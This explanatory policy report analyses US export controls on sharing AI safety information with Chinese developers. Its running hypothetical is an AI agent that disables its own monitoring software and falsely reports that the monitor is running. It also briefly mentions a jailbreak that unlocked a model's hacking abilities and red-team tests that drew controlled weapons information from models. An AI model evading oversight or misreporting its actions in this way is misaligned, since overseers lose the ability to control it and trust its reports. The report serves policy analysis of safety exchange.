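# Whether US export rules should include a dedicated exception for AI safety information

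## What do US export rules control, and what is an exception to them?

United States export controls are federal rules on what people and companies may send abroad, and they cover information as well as goods. An American company may need a government license before it gives unpublished technical information to a company in China, even if it is sharing the information only to prevent an accident. This matters to artificial intelligence (AI) developers because American and Chinese companies build similar systems and can expect some of the same failures.

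Suppose an American lab is testing a new AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks without supervision at each step. When given some ordinary instructions, the agent switches off the software that monitors it, then reports that the software is running. The lab traces the behavior to one of its training methods. A Chinese developer uses much the same method, so its model, which banks and power companies already run, probably has the same fault. The lab's engineers want to phone their counterparts in Hangzhou, and its lawyers ask whether US export rules allow the call.

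The engineers could share three kinds of information. An incident alert is a time-sensitive notice that an AI system has malfunctioned, or has been stolen or misused, in a way that threatens large-scale harm. In this case, the engineers would warn that agents trained this way can disable their own monitoring. An evaluation protocol is a written procedure for testing whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, such as the tasks and scoring rules the lab uses to provoke the fault. An alignment finding is a research result on why models act against their developers' intentions or how to prevent it, such as the lab's evidence on which training rewards produced the fault and which change removed it. All three are "safety information", but export law has no such category, so the lawyers have to fit each piece into categories that officials wrote for other purposes.

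### What information the rules reach

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority to control "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military or similar applications. According to Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, Congress drafted the Act broadly to leave agencies room for interpretation, with emerging technology and China particularly in mind. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Because the EAR reflect how far BIS has chosen to use its authority under the Act, BIS can widen or narrow many permissions by amending them, without a new act of Congress.

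An activity can fall under the EAR without needing a license. BIS's *Part 736*, the chapter on prohibitions, allows anyone to proceed without a license unless the regulations affirmatively require one.

Information comes under the EAR only if it is "technology". BIS's glossary, *Part 772*, defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, making or using an item, or for installing, running, servicing or repairing it. The information may take any form, including speech. "Development" covers everything before serial production, from design research to prototype testing.

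Whether information counts as technology under the EAR depends largely on the word "necessary" in the definition. A bare warning that an agent misbehaves doesn't help anyone build one, so the lawyers could argue that it is not technology, in which case the EAR do not restrict it. That argument is harder to make about the lab's account of how to retrain the model because, under a note to the definition, changing the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information for the changed design is technology for developing or producing it.

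The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, the chapter on scope, starts from the rule that technology is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States or originated there, wherever it is now. Foreign technology mixed with controlled American technology is generally covered too, once the American share passes 25 percent of the value (10 percent for a few embargoed destinations). The lab's American technology would therefore still be subject to the EAR if the call were routed through its London office.

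The engineers' phone call can be an export even if they ship nothing, because an export includes any transmission out of the United States and BIS counts an oral exchange as a release of technology. Sending an item from one foreign country to another is a re-export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which BIS treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If the team that found the fault includes a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, the lab may run into this rule before it contacts Hangzhou.

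### What triggers a license requirement

Information that is subject to the EAR can require a license because of what it is, who receives it or what it will be used for.

The Commerce Control List sorts items into ten categories, such as electronics and computers, and each category has a group for technology. Each entry has a code, such as 3E905, which covers know-how for a type of advanced transistor. The 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology. The entry gives the reasons for control, and a separate chart shows which countries require a license for those reasons. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list falls into a catch-all class, EAR99, which exporters can usually send without a license unless the recipient, the use or an embargo prevents it. Cremean, writing before the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, found that AI controls had focused on hardware, and that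 the few software entries covered niche systems whose developers keep the model's parameters private.

Even an item with a low classification can need a license if the recipient is on BIS's *Entity List* of foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals. BIS can add a party if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. Each entry specifies which exports need a license. For Huawei, the telecommunications company that BIS listed in 2019, the requirement covers nearly everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, gives the Chinese AI-chip firm Cambricon as another example. The same email might therefore need a license if sent to one Chinese developer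 but not if sent to another.

A rule in the Federal Register (2025) extended the list's restrictions to unlisted foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones, but BIS suspended the extension within two months.

Controls on use are the least familiar of the three grounds. CSET explains that an exporter needs a license to send any American item, listed or not, if it knows that someone will use the item to develop, produce or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and an exporter cannot escape the requirement by avoiding finding out. A companion rule bars Americans from supporting such weapons work, even with published or wholly foreign information. The lab's monitoring fault has little connection to weapons work, but an evaluation protocol that tests a model's knowledge of pathogens has more.

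BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company at short notice. Under *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, officials may tell an exporter that it now needs a license to send specified items to a particular party, on the same kind of grounds that would justify an Entity List entry. They may do so orally, with written notice to follow within two working days. Practitioners call the result an "is informed" letter. Sound legal advice can therefore become outdated within hours.

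### Five ways to permit a transfer

If the lawyers find a license requirement, or want to be sure of avoiding one, the law provides five forms of permission. They differ in who has to act and in whether they apply to recipients on the Entity List.

An exclusion takes information outside the EAR, so the recipient's status under those rules no longer matters. Published information is the main example. If the lab posts its finding on a public website, the EAR no longer restrict that finding. BIS treats a manuscript submitted to a journal or an open conference the same way, provided the author intends publication. Fundamental research is also excluded if the researchers are free to publish the results. Results become subject to the EAR when a company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary, so the rules still cover safety findings that a lab withholds because they might help someone misuse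 a model.

A license exception in the EAR authorizes an export that would otherwise need a license, as long as the export meets stated conditions. Exporters don't apply for exceptions. Under BIS's *§ 740.1 Introduction*, an exporter who uses one thereby certifies that it has met the conditions, and it must keep records. BIS already defines two terms that are close to safety information. "Vulnerability disclosure" means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, and "cyber incident response" means exchanging necessary information about a cybersecurity incident with those handling the repair. Neither definition mentions an AI system that goes wrong without an intruder.

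License exceptions mainly lift requirements that come from the control list. BIS does not let exporters use them for a party on the Entity List unless that party's own entry allows it. If BIS wrote an exception for safety information and changed nothing else, a Chinese developer on the Entity List would not benefit.

A general license also needs no application, but BIS issues it as an order for a particular class of transactions and can choose which requirements it lifts. A September 2024 order lets companies release certain quantum technology to Chinese nationals if they file annual reports, and does the same for advanced-transistor technology if the person already worked for the company. It does not apply when a listed organization is a party. BIS designed another general license, issued with the 50 percent ownership rule, to lift Entity List requirements for some affiliates. That license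 is on hold until January 10, 2027.

BIS issues an individual license when it approves one exporter's application for a specific transaction. If the recipient is on the Entity List, its entry states how BIS will review applications. For the Huawei affiliates added in 2020, the policy was a presumption of denial. A research exchange can wait for a decision more easily than an incident alert can. BIS keeps application records confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce approves disclosure, so outsiders cannot readily tell whether any AI lab has asked to share safety material, or what answer it got.

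The remaining form is a carve-out in the recipient's own Entity List entry, which narrows the license requirement for that organization alone. Huawei has had both a general license and a carve-out. From May 2019, a temporary general license allowed certain dealings with the company while its customers found other suppliers. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended that license and added a smaller, permanent permission to the "License Requirement" column of the Huawei entries. Companies may still tell listed Huawei entities about security vulnerabilities in equipment that those entities own, possess or control, according to *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions Aims to Close Loopholes*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The Commerce Department limited the permission to security research critical to keeping existing, fully operational networks and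 equipment reliable.

Even small carve-outs are politically hard to get. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides what goes on the list. It can add an entry by majority vote, but according to BIS, it must agree unanimously to modify one. A single department can therefore hold up a carve-out, at least until the dispute goes to a higher body.

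A permission can also change form. The Huawei entries once contained a second carve-out, for EAR99 technology that companies released to members of standards bodies. BIS's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) opened standards work to listed organizations more generally. Since July 2024 the permission has been an exclusion, so EAR99 technology released for work on a standard is outside the EAR if the standard is public or intended for publication. BIS counts procedures for assessing conformity with a standard as part of this work, and evaluation protocols serve a similar purpose.

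A permission for safety information, whatever its form, would cover only what BIS controls. The State Department separately controls weapons and related technical data under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, notes in its export guidance that technical data under the ITAR do not include public-domain information or general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The ITAR also restrict helping foreigners with weapons. On CSET's reading, an American who used an AI system to help a foreigner build a better weapon would need the State Department's authorization even if no rule controlled the AI system. The Energy Department has its own rules for technology used to produce special nuclear material. A protocol that tests whether a model can guide someone through enriching uranium could fall under those rules,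 and amending the EAR would not exempt it.

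## Which safety exchanges with Chinese AI developers need a license today?

An American lab can probably send an unpublished alignment finding to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer based in Hangzhou, without a license. It probably needs a license to send the same finding to Zhipu, a Beijing developer, because BIS has put Zhipu on the Entity List. No current rule singles out safety information, and since November 2026 the Commerce Control List has had no entry for the weights of advanced AI models. But officials changed the rules for one American lab three times in June 2026, so lawyers have reason to doubt how long these answers will last.

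### The rule on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put the weights of AI models on the export control list in January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office. Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts during training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) created an entry for them, 4E091, and required a license to send them to any country. Applications faced a presumption of denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the United States and 18 allied destinations, so a Chinese developer had almost no chance of getting the weights lawfully.

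The entry covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and only those that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train. BIS used computation as a proxy for performance, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. A note to the entry also exempted any closed model that took less computation than a developer would need to match the best model with published weights, so the control would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that exemptions made the control largely symbolic.

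Even if fully in force, the entry would not have stopped the engineers' call to Hangzhou, because it applied only to the weights. A lab might have needed a license under it to hand over its faulty agent for study, but not to describe the fault, the tests that exposed it or the repair.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, the trade lawyers Snyder and Iloulian reported. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, confirmed in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished rescinding it. GAO also said that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. On June 8, 2026, the license requirement for weights was still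 in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Regional stability*).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the 2025 rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed entry 4E091. The change is already in force, although BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027.

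The November rule also now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to data centers in any country if they know the centers will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This requirement doesn't affect memos, alerts or test results.

### Eighteen days of controls on Anthropic's models

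On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two AI models without using the control list. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, about its most advanced systems, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Axios' *Scoop* reported that Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for every customer.

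Officials acted after Amazon reported a jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that unlocked a model's hacking abilities. An administration official told Axios that the affected model was Mythos, but Reddie (2026) identifies it as Fable 5 in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding and said the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months.

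Two weeks later, in a letter of June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to the foreign employees of both those organizations and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained restricted. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick said the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

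As described in published accounts, the June 12 letter covered the models and did not mention research about them, so it probably did not cover a memo on why Mythos 5 misbehaves. It is less clear whether the letter covered incident logs, because they usually contain the model's outputs. Mayer Brown thinks a broad reading of the letter could require a license when foreign persons receive outputs remotely.

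The episode may also discourage labs from applying for licenses. It began when one company told the government about a flaw in another company's product, and the product was offline for every customer within hours. To apply for a license to warn a Chinese developer, a lab has to describe its own model's flaw to the department that sent that letter.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A foreign customer of a company like Anthropic sends questions over the internet to a model on the company's servers and gets answers back. Commerce treated that access as a release requiring a license, even though Anthropic's weights did not leave the United States. According to Mayer Brown, this treatment is new, and so is the idea that the model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, is a controlled item.

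BIS had taken the opposite position for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill then before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has.

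The department cited two authorities for the June 12 letter. The first is the 2018 Act's provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an EAR provision that lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second could justify a requirement that also covered Canadians. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The definition of technology is also a problem because, as Mayer Brown points out, the department never identified the item for which the models were supposedly "necessary".

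If the department was right, an engineer in California who lets a foreign colleague at the next desk use a model may be making a deemed export. Reddie compares this to giving the colleague controlled technical knowledge, and considers it debatable whether existing law supports the theory. The department lifted the controls but did not abandon the theory. The November chip rule also leaves open whether logging in to a model is an export, because its license requirement applies to the export, transfer or changed use of chips.

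A more durable control could follow. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS might place powerful models in 0Y521, a holding category for emerging items. Under the eCFR text, Commerce can do this with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments if an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The classification lapses after a year unless BIS extends or replaces it. The category can also include technology, so BIS could control the know-how for building such models along with the models themselves. Sharing alignment findings might then require a license even if the developer is not on the Entity List.

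Some officials also see export controls as a way to discipline labs. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an interview that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave to The Information in October 2026. When asked, Michael agreed that the controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and he cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology. He said Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its jailbroken model.

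Michael is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, where his duties include dealing with the labs and overseeing their incident reporting. He does not run BIS, and his interview did not change any rule. But because of his role, the lawyers who clear a call with a developer in Hangzhou have to consider how officials might react as well as what the EAR require.

### Which Chinese developers are on the Entity List

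BIS added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, two months later. Huawei, which also builds AI models, has been on the list since 2019, as have the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek. BAAI's listing may matter more for safety than the institute's size suggests, because developers meet there. The heads of Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Baichuan and ModelBest discussed advanced AI together at its 2024 conference. The Wire China reported that the listing would make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks.

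Several of the best-known developers had no entry as of mid-June 2026, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI. The interagency committee that decides on listings had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The committee gave its approval in 2025, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026), an article in Chinese state media. In the same article, China's foreign ministry responds that the United States should stop politicizing trade and technology.

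By then, BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025. Philip Luck, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called this the longest gap in more than a decade, according to the Chinese-language report *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026). So an American lab is allowed to write to DeepSeek largely because of the state of trade relations, and that permission could end the day BIS publishes an entry for DeepSeek.

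Under BIS's longstanding policy, an Entity List entry applied only to the names and addresses in it, so it didn't cover unlisted subsidiaries, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the 2025 rule on half-owned affiliates suspended until January 10, 2027. Until then, a lab may in principle email an unlisted subsidiary of Zhipu without a license, provided it doesn't know that the material will go on to the parent. After that date, the same email may need a license unless BIS extends the suspension again.

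### Six exchanges

The lab with the faulty agent can use the general rules to work out what it may send. The answers below are interpretations of those rules, because BIS has never defined safety information.

| Exchange | Does the lab need a license? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Published paper | No, whoever reads it | Very high |
| Private alignment memo to an unlisted developer | Probably not | Fairly high |
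| The same memo to a listed developer | Yes, if it explains how to change a model | High |
| Incident alert with technical logs | Unlisted recipient: probably not. Listed recipient: probably for the logs, probably not for the bare warning | Low for the logs |
| Confidential test suite | Unlisted recipient: usually not, depending on the contents. Listed recipient: yes | Moderate |
| Talk with a Chinese employee in California | No | High, unless BIS sends a letter |

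**A published paper.** Once the lab publishes its account of the monitoring fault, Zhipu's engineers may read it like anyone else. This applies only to the published text. If one of those engineers asked for the reward settings that the paper left out, answering would mean sending unpublished information to a company on the Entity List, and the lab would face the same licensing question as before publication.

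**A private memo to an unlisted developer.** The memo explains which training rewards taught agents to disable their monitoring and which change stopped them. A careful lawyer would assume that the memo counts as technology, because it helps a developer build a different model. But most technology entries on the control list cover know-how for particular listed hardware or software, and general-purpose language models have no entry. The memo is therefore probably EAR99, the catch-all class, and can go to an unlisted company in China without a license.

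Under the remaining controls, which cover use, the lab needs a license whatever the memo's classification if it knows that the recipient will apply the memo to weapons work or pass it to military intelligence. A lawyer has to decide how much weight to give the committee's approval of listing DeepSeek. The approval creates no license requirement by itself, but it is a sign that several departments see a national security risk, and an exporter can't ignore warning signs. If the memo also described how the lab's chips work, the lab would need to check it separately against the entries for advanced semiconductors.

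**The same memo to a listed developer.** Sending the memo to Zhipu would require a license even if the information is EAR99, because Entity List entries for Chinese technology companies usually cover everything subject to the EAR. BIS often reviews these applications with a presumption of denial. The lab could try cutting the memo down to a general observation, for instance that agents disable their monitoring more often when developers reward them only for finishing tasks. That observation may not be "necessary" for developing anything, which would put it outside the definition of technology. But this argument gets weaker as the lab adds the details Zhipu would need to fix its model.

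**An incident alert with technical logs.** A warning that agents trained in a certain way can switch off their monitoring is probably not technology under the export rules, so the lab could share it even with a listed company such as Zhipu. The logs might contain the agent's instructions, the commands it ran, its outputs, pieces of the lab's source code and details of the monitoring software. Most of this is probably EAR99, which generally needs no license for an unlisted recipient. For a listed one, the lab would have to assume that at least some of it needs a license and review the files before sending them.

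Logs of an agent that broke into other systems may need a license because they could include working attack code. The control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", with relief for vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. Telling a Chinese company about a flaw the agent exploited in its server fits that relief well, but telling a Chinese AI developer why the agent attacked fits it poorly, since the developer needs to know about the agent's training and has no server to repair. Of the six cases, this one is the least certain and leaves the lab the least time to get advice.

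A **confidential test suite** consists of scenarios, scoring rules and the code that runs an agent through them. BIS counts prototype testing as part of development, so the written procedure may well be technology, and the code is software. Both are probably EAR99, apart from any material on attack code or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which can trigger stricter controls. A developer could then receive the rest without a license unless it is listed. The exclusion for standards work would not cover a suite that the lab means to keep confidential.

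The lab could instead keep the tests on its own servers, let the Chinese developer connect its model, and send back only the scores. Under the three advisory opinions, the suite would not have left the country. Under the theory behind the June 12 letter, remote access could count as a release, although that letter was about access to powerful models, which are very different from a set of test questions. The scores probably would not count as technology, but an explanation of why the model failed might.

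If a colleague in California explains the fault over lunch to an engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, and the explanation includes technology, this is a deemed export to China. It needs a license only if a rule requires one for that technology, and EAR99 information doesn't need one here. BIS has been fairly relaxed about foreign employees even for more sensitive material. As of June 2026, the eCFR text exempts deemed exports from the main license requirements for advanced chips, though not from every semiconductor control. The answer could change if the engineer were a visitor from BAAI, or if she phoned Hangzhou and repeated the explanation, which would be an ordinary export. Another letter like the one of June 12, which applied to foreign employees from its first day, could also change the answer.

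### How much the rules block

The clearest restriction covers unpublished technical material sent to organizations on the Entity List, which include Zhipu, Huawei and BAAI. It blocks sending them the alignment memo and the test suite, and probably the logs. For unlisted developers, the firm prohibitions cover particular content, such as weapons information, and particular uses. Most other safety material appears lawful to send to them now.

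A company may hesitate if an exchange only appears to need no license. Commerce can pursue both civil and criminal violations, and a lab that guesses wrong takes that risk to help a competitor. Lawyers may therefore stop exchanges that no rule forbids. Outsiders cannot count these exchanges, because a call that lawyers block leaves no public record.

An ordinary license exception would fit this gap poorly, because the control list doesn't require a license for most safety material. For exchanges with DeepSeek, the exception would mostly offer reassurance, and less of it if BIS could override the exception with a letter. For exchanges with Zhipu, BIS would also have to lift the Entity List license requirement.

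## Who has proposed an exception for safety work, and what would it cover?

In late 2025, three lawyers and OpenAI separately asked the US government for a standing permission to share export-controlled information during AI safety tests. Both requests would help American labs bring in foreign experts to test the labs' models. Writers who want the United States to exchange safety information with China have mostly not addressed export law. Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an exception that names Chinese developers as recipients. Such an exception would take an idea that the lawyers and OpenAI developed for allies and vetted staff and extend it to a rival.

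### How a safety test creates controlled information

Before releasing a model, the leading American labs test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes these tests. Testers ask the model to design pathogen sequences and write the matching lab protocols, and have it engineer harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They also discuss weapon design with it at length to see whether it makes an attacker more skillful, and record how easily its safeguards fail.

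If the model does well, the transcripts may contain instructions that export rules control. The EAR cover unpublished know-how for producing pathogens such as Nipah virus and the 1918 influenza strain, and toxins such as ricin. The State Department's ITAR cover agents modified for military use. Unlike general-purpose language models, pathogens are on the Commerce Control List, so there is a license requirement here that an ordinary license exception could lift.

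The exclusion for published information often doesn't help. Labs keep these results confidential, and a model can combine public facts into guidance that no single source contains. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, a companion piece from the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, adds that a reply to one user is not publication. With help from an expert in ITAR classification, the institute asked public models from four American developers about several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that the ITAR would probably control in at least one category, in response to plain questions without any jailbreak. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result is better evidence of how far the law reaches than of how dangerous the models were.

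Many of the best biosecurity specialists are foreign, and sharing controlled information with them may require an export license. Bloomfield and colleagues give three examples: a Canadian at an AI lab who writes prompts to draw out a method for making ricin, a British lab employee who receives a protocol involving anthrax spores, and a European academic at an American university who analyzes the results. Each exchange may be a deemed export, so one round of testing could need several authorizations from two departments. A first license can take a month or more, but competition pushes labs to finish testing within weeks. A lab can delay its release, use only American testers or risk a violation. The lawyers fear that some labs will test less instead.

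The burden is lighter under the EAR than those examples suggest. Exporters need no license to send certain biological technology to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials. BIS can also grant a multiyear license for repeated transfers to named people. The ITAR are stricter, because their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out controlled information about biological agents. A British tester might therefore see the ricin material without a license but still need State Department approval for the anthrax protocol. The lawyers' article does not identify a lab that dropped a test or a tester because of the rules. Its main evidence of a practical problem is a complaint from OpenAI.

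### The exception the lawyers propose

Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to start with guidance that explains which licenses suit biosecurity tests and commits the agencies to answering applications within a fixed time. The guidance would also confirm that testing does not break the EAR's ban on Americans supporting weapons work. That ban covers any service that an American knows "may assist or benefit" the design of a biological weapon, and testers try to get a model to produce such a design. The lawyers think the ban does not apply to good-faith testing, but only BIS can confirm this.

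The agencies would then create a license exception in the EAR and a parallel exemption in the ITAR. Approved organizations could share controlled information with foreign specialists, both to test models and to improve their safeguards, without a license for each case. The lawyers suggest these conditions:

- The foreign participants come from specified low-risk countries.
- Each organization follows biosecurity protocols and screens its personnel.
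- It keeps records of its evaluations for the government to review.
- Periodic audits check that it is meeting the conditions.

The lawyers would treat chemical, radiological and nuclear tests the same way as biological ones, because labs usually run all four (known together as CBRN) alongside each other. They would keep the underlying controls, partly because the risk of liability gives developers a reason to test. A developer may be making an unlicensed export if its released model gives controlled biological information to foreign users.

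The first condition excludes China, because officials are very unlikely to put it on a list of low-risk destinations for information about biological weapons. The exception would not let a lab send a test to DeepSeek or let a Chinese citizen on a work visa join the test team in California.

Deleting the country condition would not make the proposal an exception for Chinese developers. Its specialists help an American lab examine the lab's own model, and the lab controls what they see. A Chinese developer would take the material away and use it on models that no American auditor can inspect. Of the three kinds of safety information, the proposal fully covers only evaluation protocols, and only those for CBRN. The lab whose agent switches off its monitoring could not use the exception to warn the developer in Hangzhou or explain the cause. If the developer were Zhipu, the lab would also need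 relief from the Entity List, which the lawyers had no reason to discuss.

### OpenAI's request to the White House

OpenAI made a looser request on October 27, 2025, five weeks before the lawyers' article. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent an 11-page letter, mostly about electricity and data centers, to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (Lehane 2025). In the national security section, Lehane asks the office to direct BIS and the State Department's export licensing arm to issue "general authorizations" for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work, or to confirm that companies don't need them. The authorizations would cover CBRN "and other sensitive domains". The aim is to let companies do essential testing with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy license process.

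This wording goes further than the lawyers' proposal. "Safety work" could include research as well as testing, and "other sensitive domains" could include cyberattacks. Lehane lists no eligible countries and proposes no record-keeping or audits. He does set conditions in the next paragraph, where he asks the Justice Department to give companies immunity for child-safety tests only if they work under strict containment and follow protocols cleared by the department or a similarly reputable body.

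Even so, the letter is probably not a request to share tests with Chinese developers. "Vetted personnel" most naturally means a company's own staff and contractors. Elsewhere, Lehane treats China as the rival to outbuild and urges the government to add 100 gigawatts of energy capacity a year to close an "electron gap".

Neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have answered the request publicly. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in June 2026. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) lists the order's main points as stronger cybersecurity, a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing models, and enforcement of computer-crime laws. It does not mention an export authorization for testing. The November 2026 BIS chip rule amended Part 740, the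 part of the EAR that contains license exceptions, but the rule's summary mentions no authorization for safety testing. The June letter to Anthropic added restrictions instead, and these covered the company's own foreign employees.

### A drafted exemption in antitrust law

Proposals to change antitrust law come closer to covering all three kinds of safety information. Rival companies that share information can look like a cartel, so their lawyers may block safety exchanges even between two American labs. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that labs should have legal protection when they tell one another about incidents and near misses or exchange evaluation metrics and alignment methods.

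An Ohio congressman has put a similar idea into statutory language. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would protect companies that exchange information in good faith and only to address certain AI risks. One of those risks is that an AI system substantially reduces its developer's ability to monitor, control or disable it, which describes the monitoring fault well. A recipient would have to use the information for safety and keep reasonable internal controls against other uses. A company relying on the exemption in court would have to prove that it qualified.

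Someone drafting an export exception could borrow much of this, particularly the definitions of risk and the duty on recipients. But Latta's text removes only antitrust liability, so a lab that sent its alignment memo to Zhipu could still violate the EAR. It also counts some AI development by a "covered nation", a legal category that includes China, among the risks that companies may cooperate against.

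### Writers who want safety exchange with China

The writers who want American safety knowledge to reach China have mostly written about diplomacy. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Carnegie Endowment), proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would reduce AI risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. The two sides would also share some information about emerging threats and ways to detect and limit dangerous capabilities. Any binding agreement would be a bonus.

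Sheehan admits that learning to test for a capability can be close to learning how to build it. His rule of thumb is that if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. He doesn't say how to measure those percentages, so an exporter could not use the rule to decide whether to send a memo. If direct technical exchange looks too risky, he suggests that the two sides discuss broader approaches to testing instead. He expects both sides to benefit, since Chinese researchers may make the next advance in safety.

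Sheehan would use the official dialogue the two governments agreed to hold after the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, and unofficial meetings for less sensitive subjects. The EAR matter most at the unofficial meetings, because an American researcher who shares unpublished technology there with someone from BAAI may need a license. Sheehan discusses export controls only as something China might try to bargain over.

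At the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, take up the parallel approach and are more specific about its content. They would have the two sides exchange testing protocols, alignment measures and techniques for keeping models inside safe environments. These are close to the three kinds of safety information. Each side might also promise to contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened. But the participants would be senior officials and experts from government agencies, and the agenda would leave out export controls, so the proposal doesn't address what an American company may send to a Chinese one.

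In a separate article, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes a longer-term plan in which cloud providers and model-sharing sites would host foreign open models only after those models pass American safety certification. Chinese developers would then need to know what the tests require. That would give the United States a commercial reason to share at least some protocols, although it could do so by publishing them.

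Singer (2026), another Carnegie researcher, favors US-China talks on how to organize red teams, the groups that try to make a model misbehave. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, he would bar both sides from sharing specialist biological knowledge that could increase risks, and from explaining how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. These limits would exclude much of the material that Bloomfield and colleagues want to share with allied experts, so an exception for China would need to cover different information as well as a different list of countries.

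In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls on both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling models. It thinks the United States would benefit even if China published nothing. Labs would not need an exception to publish this research. The think tank also cites a Reuters report of an American proposal to ask US and Chinese labs to share information that could prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The American proposal comes closest of all these ideas to naming Chinese developers as recipients, but the report does not mention any change to the EAR.

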